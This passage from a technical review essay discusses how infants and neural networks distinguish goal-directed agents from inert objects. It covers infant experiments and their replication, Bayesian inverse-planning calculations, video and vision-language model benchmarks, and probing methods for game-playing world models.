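| Steepness of a ramp | 24 | 30.94 s | 27.05 s |
| Width of a gap | 32 | 23.05 s | 17.47 s |

The ramps controlled for the distance and speed of travel. But the character still had to climb higher for the target it valued more, and babies might simply have learned that agents go higher for better things. The gaps removed that shortcut, because all the jumps across them had the same height and duration. (To show that the gaps were dangerous, the experimenters first let a ball roll off the edge of each one and shatter.)

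The effects were between 0.4 and 0.5 standard deviations. Each experiment is only moderately convincing, with p-values from 0.015 to 0.019, two of them one-tailed. Together the 80 infants give a much stronger result, and the team had fixed its sample sizes and analyses in advance. Simpler models that used only effort, only rewards or particular visual cues couldn't account for all of these results and earlier ones. The three experiments show that babies can work out how much an agent values its goals, but none had an inanimate control, such as a ball that somebody throws over barriers, to test whether babies also attribute goals to inert things.

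### The replication record

Many laboratories have repeated Woodward's result, usually with a few dozen babies at a time, and have extended it from grasping to pointing, gazing and other actions. This record is good but not ideal, because journals publish successes more readily than failures. The detour effect has recent support from *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility*, in which 24 twelve-month-olds looked longer when a character made a needless detour than when it went straight to its object. The data were 324 times as probable if babies expect efficient movement as if they don't (a Bayes factor of 324).

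A better-known finding about infants and agents has been much harder to replicate. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported that babies who had watched a character struggle to climb a hill preferred another character that helped it to one that hindered it. In a 2011 study of the same preference, Hamlin and Karen Wynn found that 75% of infants chose the helper. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* describes two attempts to replicate the 2011 result, in which 62.5% and 50% of infants chose the helper, neither significantly above chance.

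*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) then repeated the hill experiment with a far larger sample. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, of whom 567 were included in the analysis. The helper was chosen by 49.34% of infants. In a comparison condition, the characters pushed an inanimate object up or down the hill, and 55.85% of infants chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed significantly from chance or from the other. If half of the 567 saw the helper and hinderer, the margin of error is about six percentage points, which rules out a preference near 75%.

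Choosing the helper takes much more than seeing a goal, because the baby also has to see that the push helps the climber get up the hill, and then like the pusher for it. The study of helping and utility tested some of these steps separately. It found no support for the idea that 12-month-olds understand helping as raising someone else's utility, but in similar animations they did expect the character in need of help to head efficiently for its object. The failed replication therefore counts against an early preference for helpers, but not against the findings of the three goal experiments. Of these, Woodward's and Gergely's have broader support, while the evidence from Liu and colleagues comes from 80 infants, all tested in one team's experiments.

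### From actions back to goals

Inverse planning infers an agent's goals or beliefs by asking which of them would make its observed actions sensible. It starts from a planner, a rule that gives the probability of each action for an agent with a given goal, and runs it backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

The last term is the prior, the probability of the goal before any action. The planner has to be noisily rational, meaning that it usually but not always picks the best action. A perfect planner would give a wasted step a probability of zero, so a single stumble would rule out the true goal for good. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, who built a model for a machine version of the infant tests, use the standard formula for the probability of action a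 in state s:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)).

The sum runs over all available actions a′. Q(s, a) is minus the total cost of reaching the goal if the agent starts with action a, and β measures how efficient the agent is. At β = 0 the agent moves at random, and when β is large it nearly always takes the lowest-cost route.

Suppose that moving straight to the large circle takes two units less effort than jumping. With no barrier, an agent with β = 1 jumps with probability 1/(1 + e²), or 0.12, and one with β = 3 jumps with probability 0.0025. With the barrier in place, the straight route is blocked, so jumping becomes close to certain. The jump is therefore expected when there is a barrier and surprising when there isn't, as it was for Gergely's babies.

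Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model also learns β from an agent's behavior over several trials, which suggests another explanation of Gergely's control group. Babies who see a circle jump repeatedly over nothing may still attribute a goal to it but conclude that it is inefficient, so another pointless jump would not surprise them.

### A worked example of the swap

A dot sits on a line, midway between object A on the left and object B on the right. If it is drifting, it steps left or right with equal probability. If it is heading for A or B, it steps towards its target 80% of the time. (If the length of the journey is measured in steps, a step the wrong way adds two, and 80% corresponds to a β of about 0.69.) The dot takes three steps towards A.

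| | Drift | Goal A | Goal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Probability of one step towards A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability of three such steps | 0.125 | 0.512 | 0.008 |
| Prior × probability of the three steps | 0.0625 | 0.128 | 0.002 |
| Posterior (the row above divided by its sum, 0.1925) | 0.325 | 0.665 | 0.010 |

Drift began twice as likely as goal A and is now half as likely. To predict the next step, weight each hypothesis's forecast by its posterior:

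0.325 × 0.5 + 0.665 × 0.8 + 0.010 × 0.2 ≈ 0.70.

Once we swap the objects and put the dot back in the middle, A is on the right, so the observer expects a step to the right with probability 0.70. The observer seems to pass Woodward's test only because it has no hypothesis that the dot simply goes left.

Another hypothesis is a habit of stepping left 80% of the time, whatever is there. A steady wind from the right would produce the same steps, so this hypothesis also covers an inert object under a constant force. If the habit gets the same weight as each goal, the priors become 0.4 for drift and 0.2 for each of the others.

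| | Drift | Goal A | Goal B | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Posterior after three steps left, with A on the left | 0.195 | 0.399 | 0.006 | 0.399 |
| Probability of a step right after the swap | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Posterior after one step right | 0.196 | 0.641 | 0.003 | 0.160 |
| Posterior after three steps right | 0.105 | 0.881 | <0.001 | 0.014 |

Before the swap, goal A and the habit are equally likely, and no number of further steps to the left would change that. After the swap, each step to the right multiplies the odds of goal A over the habit by four, so the odds are 64 to 1 after three steps.

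Because of the tie, this observer gives a step to the right a probability of 0.498 just after the swap, so it has no real expectation either way. A baby who reasoned like this would look equally long at both test events, as three-month-olds do. Repeated reaches for a toy in one place can't break the tie. So if nine-month-olds expect the hand to follow the toy, they must have thought before the experiment that goals are likelier than habits, at least for hands. Leaving drift and goal B aside, odds of four to one for the goal would give a reach towards the old toy a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

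### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices, which gave the path costs in the first section, is the same calculation with more hypotheses on each side. Their observer starts with even odds and computes

P(agent | path) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the average probability that the agent descriptions give to the path, and M_d the average for the device descriptions. A device's table of reactions has 24 entries, one for each combination of four last moves and six kinds of square, so there are 4²⁴ possible tables, or about 280 trillion. The observer therefore has to learn the entries from the path. The first time the object meets a new combination, each of the four moves has a probability of one in four. Walking round the walls uses a few combinations over and over, so it soon becomes cheap to describe. A purposeful route through a maze keeps changing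 direction in response to the same kind of square, which no such table can predict well.

Agents can also change goals. For the path that turns from one balloon to another, the agent description scored better than the device description only because Orseau and colleagues let the goal change at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). With a single fixed goal, the agent description would have scored 92.14, well above the device description (lower is better), and an observer that considered only fixed-goal agents would have concluded that the path came from a device. Whether an observer recognises an agent therefore depends on which kinds of agent it has considered.

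In their experiments, though, the balloons never move, so a goal of reaching the magenta balloon predicts the same path as a goal of reaching the square where it hangs. To tell the two goals apart, an experimenter would have to move the balloons and give the observer goals of both kinds.

Inverse planning now works on much richer scenes. *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to animations in the style of Heider and Simmel, in which two shapes push objects about and help or obstruct each other. The model generates hypotheses about both shapes' goals, strengths and attitudes to each other, simulates the resulting motion, and favours hypotheses whose simulated paths stay close to the real ones. On 100 test films, people identified the goals correctly 78% of the time. The model was statistically indistinguishable from them in three of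 four kinds of scene, but did worse in the fourth, where the shapes compete for one object, scoring 59% against people's 76%. A version with no simulated physics also fell short of human performance.

Even so, Ying and colleagues supplied the 36 possible goals themselves. In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) point out that every probabilistic model of this kind describes one sort of agent in one sort of task, such as a student choosing between food trucks, so none is a general theory of mind. They propose representing the general theory as a programming language with built-in terms such as "knows" and "wants", which can be used to write a model for each new situation. In the example of the dot, adding one hypothesis by hand changed a confident forecast to a 50-50 one. Babies and trained networks have no modeller to list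 their hypotheses, so researchers have to test which ones they use.

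## Testing what a world model predicts about agents

An experimenter can test whether a network predicts that agents will pursue goals by giving it the start of a scene and having it predict the rest. The network predicts the next moment, uses that prediction as input to predict the moment after, and repeats this until the end of the scene. Researchers call the predicted sequence a rollout.

A fair test should present agents and objects to the network in the same form, so that it can tell them apart only by their behaviour. The sequence shown to the network should stop just before the point where pursuing a goal and simply carrying on by momentum would lead to different places. Forecasts are usually scored by average displacement error, the mean distance between predicted and true positions, but this may not show whether the network predicted the right outcome. Suppose an agent carries a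 jug ten metres to a table, at one metre per step, and the forecast covers 20 steps. One network predicts that the agent will start five steps late and then deliver the jug. Another predicts the first six metres exactly, but then predicts that the agent will leave the jug there, four metres short of the table. Both have an average error of 2.5 metres, but only the first predicted a delivery. Experimenters therefore need to score events, such as whether the jug arrives, as well as distances.

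### Predicting a delivery

*Animate Agent World Modeling Benchmark* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) followed this procedure with more than 45,000 simulated trials. In each trial, two robots and three objects, such as a jug, a purse and a vase, share a room with a third figure that never moves. A robot might fetch one or all three objects for this figure, help, chase or copy the other robot, undo the other robot's work, wander about or stand still. Each trial lasts 50 seconds, divided into 300 steps. The network receives seven numbers for each robot and object, three for position and four for rotation, rather than images, so the input format doesn't distinguish robots from objects.

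In the main test, the opening ends when a robot picks up an object. The robot always takes that object to the motionless figure, so a network that has learned this can predict the outcome with certainty. Cross and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if the object came within 2.0 units of the figure. None of the six baseline networks got more than half of the trials right, and two got fewer than 10%. The networks often predicted that the robot would keep moving in the same direction or stay where it was.

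When the opening was five steps longer, the robot was already on its way, and every baseline improved greatly. A delivery took about 16 steps on average, so five steps were often enough to show where a straight line would lead. A network that only extends the robot's motion can therefore do well on this easier version.

The networks also predicted movement for objects that nobody had touched. Cross and colleagues added up each object's step-by-step movement during the rollout and counted the object as moved if the total exceeded 4.0 units. Two networks predicted almost constant motion for objects that should have stayed still. Others were better at keeping objects still but missed more of the objects that robots moved. Average displacement error captures only part of this problem, because an object can jitter throughout a rollout without getting far from where it started.

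These networks were small and their designs are now several years old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The method is still useful, but a network could score well by using either of two shortcuts. The motionless figure always stands in the same place, so a network could learn that anything a robot picks up drifts towards that spot, as if a force pulled it there. Moving the figure between trials would test for this. If the robots always came first in the list of five, a network could also learn that the first two entries move by themselves, which shuffling the list would prevent.

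Cross and colleagues also gave one network an extra input, the true final state of the scene. This "oracle" predicted deliveries far better than the other networks, and its position error fell after step 100 while theirs built up. They concluded that the main difficulty is working out which event comes next, and that a network can fill in the path once it has the ending. But the final state includes the position of the delivered object, which is what the test asks the network to predict. The result therefore shows that long rollouts weren't the main obstacle, but not that a network could learn to infer the ending, or that it would do so by representing a goal. The oracle was also poor at simulating a robot lifting an object, since the object's final position doesn't help with that.

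### Infant tests for machines

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) adapts several infant experiments into tests of surprise for networks. Each episode begins with eight short animations in which a simple shape moves around a grid, seen from above. A ninth animation comes in two versions, one that fits the shape's earlier behaviour and one that doesn't. The network gets the pair right if its largest prediction error is higher for the version that doesn't fit, so guessing scores 50%.

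The networks first trained on 28,000 simpler episodes. Some showed a shape finding its way to a single object, and others showed a shape choosing between two objects right beside it. The tests combined these skills, so a network couldn't succeed just by recognising a familiar kind of episode.

Gandhi and colleagues tested three networks. Two predicted the shape's next action, and the third predicted the next video frame. One of the two action predictors was recurrent, meaning it processed a sequence step by step and kept a running memory. The last column below gives the scores of the Bayesian model by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, whose formula for noisy planning appeared in the previous section.

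| What the network should expect | Action network | Recurrent action network | Frame network | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent follows its preferred object to a new place | 26.3% | 48.3% | 47.6% | 99.7% |
| One agent's preference doesn't carry over to another | 48.7% | 48.2% | 50.3% | 99.2% |
| An agent takes the shortest path when a barrier moves or disappears | 94.0% | 92.8% | 99.2% | 94.9% |
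| An agent that took needless detours may go on doing so | 73.8% | 56.5% | 50.1% | 96.6% |
| An agent may settle for another object if it can't reach its favourite | 76.9% | 81.6% | 74.0% | 99.7% |
| An agent fetches a key only if a barrier is in the way | 67.0% | 77.9% | 79.9% | 98.5% |

The 26.3% in the first row is more informative than the scores near 50% because it is well below chance. This network scored so low because it had learned to predict that the shape would go to the old place, a habit that Woodward designed the toy swap to expose. In about 70% of trials, the two recurrent networks (the frame network was also recurrent) predicted that the shape would go to the nearer object, regardless of its preference.

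The networks predicted that every shape would take the shortest route to an object, even after eight animations in which the shape had made detours with no barrier in its way (fourth row). This may explain their apparent success on Gergely's barrier test (third row). Twelve-month-olds who had watched a circle make unnecessary jumps, by contrast, didn't expect it to start moving efficiently.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model learns an agent's preferences as well as its efficiency from the eight animations, and it excludes unreachable objects as possible goals. It then measures how much the test animation changes its estimates of the agent's goal and efficiency, and how improbable the agent's movements are. If any of these three values is large, the model treats the animation as implausible. Its success shows that a goal-based account can solve the benchmark, but the model's designers supplied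 the map, the rules of movement and the idea that agents have goals.

In the same year, Shu and colleagues published AGENT, a benchmark with similar tests, and compared the results with adults' judgments. Gandhi and colleagues point out that AGENT's training and test episodes differ only in fairly minor ways, and that the action-predicting approach did better on AGENT than on BIB. A network could therefore do well on AGENT partly by finding the training episode that looks most like the test. Even so, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that, on AGENT too, networks with few built-in assumptions often failed to generalise as people do, and that a Bayesian planner again did better.

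*Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (Treger and Ullman, 2025) reports that in a 2023 study by Stojnić and colleagues, infants expected agents to head for objects, while BIB's networks often predicted that agents would head for places. Researchers have since tested transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on the same tasks.

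A more basic limitation of BIB for this question is that nothing in it rolls, falls or slides. A network that treated everything that moves as an agent could therefore get a perfect score without distinguishing agents from inert things.

### The swap test with a pushed object

Treger and Ullman included the missing comparison. They showed 200 adults one video each, with two objects at the top of the screen. In half of the videos, an animate actor such as a girl or a dog came in from below and went to one of the objects. In the other half, a pendulum struck an inanimate thing such as a ball, which then rolled towards one of the objects. The two objects then swapped places, and the viewer chose between two pictures of what would happen next. The correct answer was that the girl would go to the same object in its new place, whereas the ball would roll in the same direction as before.

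Treger and Ullman gave the same videos to eight vision-language models, which take images or video along with text. The eight were a newer model and an older or smaller one from each of four companies. The last column below is the percentage of animate actors that the viewer predicted would follow the object, minus the same percentage for inanimate actors. A viewer that predicts the same thing for every actor scores zero.

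| Viewer | Animate, correct | Inanimate, correct | Difference in object-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85% | 88% | 73 |
| Adults | 75% | 81% | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 90% | 53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 58% | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 94% | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 50% | 3 |
| Qwen VL Max | 48% | 49% | −3 |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 60% | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41% | 47% | −12 |

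With 100 videos of each kind, the margin of error on the difference is up to 14 points, so the bottom four models do not reliably distinguish the two kinds, while the top four clearly do. Claude Opus 4.6 predicted that 37% of animate actors would follow the object, but only 6% of inanimate ones, so it distinguished the two kinds despite a strong bias towards repeated paths. The first column alone does not show this. GPT-5.2 had the opposite bias, and predicted that 42% of the inanimate things would follow their objects.

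The models could have passed without any general concept of an agent, because the pictures showed familiar things. A model trained on text about girls, dogs, balls and pendulums can apply a separate rule to each, and its training text may also have described Woodward's experiment. A better test would show the same plain square in both conditions, starting to move by itself in one and being pushed in the other. Infants pass a version of this test. In a 2005 study by Luo and Baillargeon, which Treger and Ullman describe, five-month-olds who had seen a box start moving on its own then treated it as having a goal.

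Treger and Ullman also trained pairs of networks to predict which way an actor would go. Both networks saw the same scenes, but one also received the label "animate" or "non-animate", with no explanation of what it meant. With 320 training examples, the network with labels reached 100% accuracy and the one without reached about 80%. Four times as much data raised the network without labels only to 87%. When the researchers then trained both networks on new actors as well as new objects, the one without labels reached 65% and the one with labels again reached 100%.

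The labels provided much of the answer, since in these scenes they determined whether the actor would follow the object or repeat its path. Another experiment therefore put the information into the scenes by adding two opening frames that showed whether the actor could move on its own. A network that first learned to classify actors from those frames, and then learned to predict their choices, was nearly perfect. One that learned everything at once reached about 60% with 640 training examples and 85% with the largest dataset. So a network can be slow to learn the distinction even when its input contains all the evidence and using it would improve its predictions.

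### Triangles without faces

Abstract shapes avoid the problem of familiar pictures. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed nine vision-language models 12 silent clips of two triangles. In four clips, one triangle coaxes, mocks or tricks the other. In another four, one chases or follows the other, and in the last four they drift independently. The models described each clip in their own words. Three other language models then graded, from 0 to 5, how much intention each description attributed to the triangles.

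The models averaged 2.31 for the clips with coaxing and trickery, 1.97 for chasing and following, and 0.92 for drifting. Adults in an earlier study averaged 4.3 for coaxing and trickery. On average, the models distinguished purposeful movement from drifting but barely distinguished trickery from a plain chase. The low score for drifting suggests that they seldom detected agents where there were none.

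These scores may underestimate the models, because they never saw the triangles move. Zhang and colleagues turned each clip of about 20 seconds into a single image, a grid of 16 stills. At first, none of the nine models followed the intended pattern of attributing most intention to trickery, less to chasing and least to drifting. Five models did when the researchers numbered the stills, so some of the difficulty was evidently in reading the grid. The graders also knew which kind of clip each description was about, which could have exaggerated the differences in scores between the kinds.

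A model might get the order right just from how close together the triangles stay. Zhang and colleagues checked for this kind of shortcut by showing four of the models the stills in reverse order, and the average score hardly changed. That suggests a shortcut but doesn't prove one, because a chase in reverse is still a chase with the roles exchanged, and nearly all of Heider and Simmel's viewers still described human actions when the film ran backwards. Asking the models which triangle is chasing the other would be a better test, since the answer should change when the stills are reversed.

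### Surprise in video models

Surprise tests can also be run on networks that learn from ordinary video. The best-known results come from V-JEPA, the predecessor of the V-JEPA 2 models in the first section. It turns video into an internal code and learns to predict the code for missing parts of the video, without drawing the pixels. To measure its surprise, researchers give it the first part of a clip, let it predict the code for what follows, and compute

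surprise = distance(predicted code, code of what actually happened).

In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA on pairs of clips that were alike except that one contained something impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. V-JEPA's prediction error was higher for the impossible clip in 98% of pairs on one benchmark, 66% on a second and 62% on a third. Untrained networks of the same design, used as a baseline, scored close to 50% overall. On one set of clips about whether objects have enough support, untrained networks scored 58% and trained ones 98%.

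V-JEPA did well on tests of whether objects continue to exist, but no better than untrained networks on collisions. For each property, Garrido and colleagues chose the opening length that gave the best score, so their results show each model's best performance and could be higher than a single fixed setting would give.

Two papers from 2026 question what such scores mean. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tested V-JEPA 2 on clips of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. At the height of the platform, the ball either stopped or kept falling. If the model had learned that solid surfaces hold objects up, its prediction error should have been higher for the impossible events, which were falling through the platform and stopping over the gap. Its average error was higher for stopping in both cases, so the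 error followed the ball's movement regardless of whether that movement was possible.

Besides testing the gap, Hristov and colleagues looked for a fixed level of error above which a clip would count as impossible. The level they chose using separate scenes wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible clips, including every one in which the ball came to rest on the platform. If they had tested only the gap, V-JEPA 2 would have seemed to understand support. In another experiment, freezing a video on a single frame tended to raise a V-JEPA 2 model's error, although nothing impossible happens in a still picture.

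Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, examined whether the error arises at the right place and time. They marked the part of each impossible clip where the violation becomes visible and compared the error there with the error over the whole clip. For a V-JEPA model partway through training on video from cameras worn by young children, the two measures disagreed on 28.7% of 150 pairs. In 19 pairs the model seemed to detect the violation only because its error was higher somewhere else. In 24 others its error was higher at the violation, as it should be, but errors elsewhere outweighed this. The model got fewer than half of the pairs right on either measure, and by the end of training the two measures agreed on about 89% of pairs.

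Hristov and colleagues came close to testing agents in one further experiment. They used LeWorldModel, a small network that predicts the results of actions, on a task in which a blue agent pushes a grey block. The network's error was higher when they painted the block in the agent's blue than when they painted it orange, a colour new to the task. It was also higher when they painted the agent in the block's grey than when they painted it purple. Nearly all of the difference came from how the network encoded the new colours, not from a change in its predictions, so the result is not clear evidence that the network reserved blue for things that push. Hristov and colleagues leave open whether it represents the roles of pusher and pushed at all.

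### A matched test for agents

The main experiments in these three papers concern physical events, and none of the papers includes a matched comparison of agents with inert things. BIB ran a surprise test about agents on a frame-predicting network, but that network was trained on a simple grid world, and BIB has no inert movers. The platform-and-gap design could provide the missing comparison if the swap test replaced the falling ball. A plain square would go to one of two objects, either on its own or after a push. The objects would then swap places, and the square would either repeat its old path or take a new one to the same object.

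Write E for the network's prediction error. The result to look for is

D = [E(self-starting, old path) − E(self-starting, new path)] − [E(pushed, old path) − E(pushed, new path)].

If the old path is harder to predict, the extra error adds the same amount to both brackets and cancels out. If self-starting squares are harder to predict on any path, that extra error also cancels out. A positive D would mean that the old path is more surprising, relative to the new one, when the square moves by itself. To guard against the problem that Xu and Cai found, the experimenter should measure the error around the square, from the moment the two paths separate.

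D could be positive even if the network had learned only that pushed things keep their direction and made no particular prediction about self-starting ones. The first bracket should therefore be positive too. V-JEPA also handles clips of only three to four seconds, which leaves little time for a square to show what it prefers. A wall between the square and a single object might work better.

### Worlds with several players

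Most world models of games take one player's controls as input and treat everyone else as part of the surroundings. Several models from 2026 take every player's controls. *MIRA* (Hu, Volhejn and colleagues, 2026) trained one on 10,000 hours of Rocket League, a video game in which two teams of cars try to knock a ball into a goal. From four players' key presses, the model generates all four players' views of the match at 20 frames per second.

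Hu and colleagues point out that such a model can make errors unrelated to bad physics. It can assign an action to the wrong player, so that one player's key press makes another player's car jump. It can fail to respond to one player's keys. It can also mix up the effects of several players' actions, so that a car steers correctly only while another player is braking. The generated video might look convincing despite these errors.

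To measure control, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise key presses from video. They compared how well it recovered the intended keys from generated video and from a compressed copy of the real match, and expressed the result as a ratio, where 1 means the actions are equally visible in both. In tests with a single player, a model that predicted a compressed code scored 0.91, while two that predicted pixels directly scored 0.61 and 0.49.

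If a model ignored one player, that player's ratio should fall. An experimenter could catch the other two errors by running the same opening twice and changing only one player's key presses. Only that player's car should change course, at least until it hits something or another driver has reason to react.

A model could pass all of these tests without representing any player as an agent. Hu and colleagues note that the game is nearly deterministic once all four players' actions are known. The model can therefore predict the cars' movements from those actions without working out what anyone is trying to do. Single-player models have a harder task in this respect. One that Hu and colleagues mention, the World and Human Action Model, learned from four-against-four matches but receives only one player's controls, so it has to predict the other seven players from what appears on screen.

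Hu and colleagues' model sometimes has to do the same task. During training they hid some players' key presses at random, so the model learned to drive those cars itself, which they call a limited form of agent modelling. But copies of a single bot drove every car in the training data, so the model could do well by learning that bot's habits, such as how it turns when the ball is to its left. A stronger test would include drivers with other aims, such as one that only guards its own goal, and check whether the model's forecasts adapt after a few seconds of footage of them.

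Models that generate video can also lose track of the players. *MASS* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares several designs on a multiplayer version of Snake, in which each player steers a snake towards food. A program tried to recover the state of the game from the generated frames. It scored 0.128 out of 1 on frames from the best purely video-based model and 0.764 on frames from the paper's own model. The video-based models smeared or misplaced snakes, and two of them kept little beyond the selected player's snake. The views they generated of the same world at the same moment almost always disagreed.

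Cai and colleagues' system avoids such disagreements by keeping one shared list of everything in the game and drawing every view from it. Each snake's record includes its body, its heading and whether it is alive, while food has a different type of record. The designers wrote that distinction into the list, so the system's success isn't evidence that a network would learn it. The system also doesn't predict what other players want. If a player's connection drops, that player's computer continues the game for a while but leaves everyone else's actions blank.

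## Testing what game-playing agents and world models represent inside

A network can correctly predict that a paddle will follow a ball without representing the paddle as an agent, so researchers also study the network's activations. Games suit this work because the game program keeps an exact record of where everything is, which researchers can use to train probes.

### How to judge a probe

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against a ceiling as well as the floor that simple inputs set. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could get from the network's full input. The normalised score is

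U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

U is 0 when the probe does only as well as the simple inputs, negative when it does worse, and 1 when it recovers everything the input reveals.

Suppose a probe separates agents from objects with 95% accuracy. Agents tend to move faster in these clips, and a classifier that uses only average speed gets 93%. A few clips are ambiguous, so even a perfect classifier would get only 99%. Then U = (0.95 − 0.93) / (0.99 − 0.93), or about 0.33, so the probe achieves only a third of the possible improvement over speed. Now suppose the experimenter picks new clips in which agents and objects move equally fast. Speed alone gives 50%, the ceiling is 95% and the probe gets 80%. The probe's accuracy has dropped by 15 points, but U has doubled to 0.67, and the second result is much better evidence that the network computes something about agents.

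Garg calls the gap between floor and ceiling the headroom. Without it, no probe can show that the network adds anything. The headroom disappears if every agent in the clips is fast and every object is slow, because speed alone is then enough to identify the agents, and the floor rises to the ceiling. It also disappears if the clips show identical dots and end before anything has to turn, because a mouse then can't be distinguished from a ball, and the ceiling drops to the floor.

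The headroom also matters when researchers test a network on unfamiliar data. Garg trained transformers to combine the results of several statistical studies, then tested them on data with more noise. U rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82, even though the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, because the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 while the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09. The score alone would have suggested that the network represented the variable less well. The same could happen with a probe for agents when researchers test it on new creatures and layouts.

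U depends on which simple inputs the experimenter picks, so Garg recommends stating them before seeing the probe's score. His re-analysis of the Othello networks shows how much the choice can matter. A move in Othello flips the opponent's discs that it traps, so discs change colour during the game. Garg calculated a floor using only which player had placed each disc, ignoring all flips, and still got 80% of squares right. A linear probe for "black", "white" or "empty" scored lower, at 74%. A linear probe for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" scored 99% against a floor of 81%, recovering 92% of the headroom.

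An Othello network predicts the moves of both sides, so "mine" refers to whichever player moves next. The labels "mine" and "theirs" therefore swap every turn and don't distinguish a self from an opponent. The network needs these labels to work out which moves are legal, but it doesn't need to represent either player as wanting to win. Many of these networks learned from random legal moves, so neither player in their training games was trying to win.

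A high U doesn't show that the network uses the information, so a causal intervention has to follow. Usually the experimenter pushes the activations along the probe's direction. Almost any large push will change the output, so the experimenter should also push equally hard in random directions. The push along the probe's direction should have a larger effect than the random ones, and the effect should be the predicted one. For example, if the representation of a mouse is shifted towards "inert", the forecast should show the mouse bouncing off the wall, not just a blurred mouse.

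Random directions are a fair control but not a strict one. In a layer of 256 activations, a random direction typically overlaps the probe's direction by only 1/√256, or about 6%. But activations usually vary a lot along a few directions and little along most others, so a random push may be along a direction the network seldom uses. A stricter control uses directions along which the activations vary about as much as they do along the probe's.

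### The ball and the opponent in Pong

The video game Pong puts an agent and an inert object on the same screen. Two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and in the single-player version the computer controls one paddle. The ball follows fixed rules, while the computer tries to move its paddle into the ball's path.

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, on Pong and Breakout. In Breakout, a single player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 codes and uses a transformer to predict the next ones, while DIAMOND produces the next frame by gradually removing noise from an image. Zhang took 10,000 frames from each game and trained probes to read the positions of the ball and the paddles, including the opponent's paddle in Pong. Zhang scored the probes by R², the share of a variable's variation that a probe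 explains. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value is worse than that.

In Pong, linear probes predict the ball's position with an R² of 0.97 from IRIS and 0.98 from DIAMOND. Zhang does not compare the ball with the opponent's paddle, so the study gives no evidence that either model encodes them differently. A difference in probe scores would not have been enough to show this, because a paddle is larger than the ball and moves along a single line, which makes it easier to locate whether or not an agent controls it.

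The Breakout results show that a high probe score can mean little. A probe on IRIS's activations predicted the paddle's position with an R² of 0.9994, but a probe on the raw pixels scored 0.9989. With a ceiling of 1, these scores give a U of 0.45, which is meaningless because the pixel score varied between test splits by more than the 0.0005 difference between the two probes.

The ball is harder to find. A linear probe on raw pixels scored −1.31, and Garg advises against computing U from a floor so far below zero. IRIS's compression stage is a more useful floor because it processes single frames before the transformer makes any predictions. A probe on that stage scored 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and one on the best transformer layer scored 0.85. With a ceiling of 1, U is about 0.12, so the transformer added little to what the compressed frame already contained. Zhang suggests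 that the transformer deals mainly with motion, which a probe trained on positions in single frames would miss. That seems plausible, but goals also appear over time, so the probes would have missed those too.

Zhang also pushed IRIS's activations along the probes' directions in Breakout. Harder pushes changed the predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96. But Zhang reports no random-direction control, and a harder push in any direction will usually change the output more. Zhang measured the changes using KL divergence, which gives how far apart two sets of probabilities are but not how they differ, so the results don't show whether pushing "ball" to the right moved the predicted ball to the right. Pushes on the paddle's position changed the predictions about 16 times as much as pushes on the ball's, but the paddle's size could explain this as easily as its importance.

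These probes read the positions of objects but not their kinds, so the study doesn't test any of the four claims in the first section. A closer test could shift the ball's encoded height in Pong and check whether the predicted position of the opponent's paddle follows. Shifting the paddle's encoded height should not change the ball's predicted course until the two are about to meet. Even then, the model might have learned only that this paddle copies the ball's height, so the experiment would also need opponents that play differently. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) presents software for running such a test on several kinds of world model, but demonstrates it from start to finish on only one.

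### Reading a partner's destination

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses a stronger method to study planning in a network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. A bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The network learned by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error with rewards, and its designers did not give it a world model.

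Bush and colleagues first used probes to predict, for each square, whether the player would later step onto it and from which side, and whether the player would later push a box off it and in which direction. Probes on the network's activations did far better than baseline probes on the board itself. The researchers then watched the network form plans by extending paths forward from boxes and backward from targets, and by replacing routes that turned out to be blocked. Finally, they altered the plan inside the network and steered the player into carrying out the altered version.

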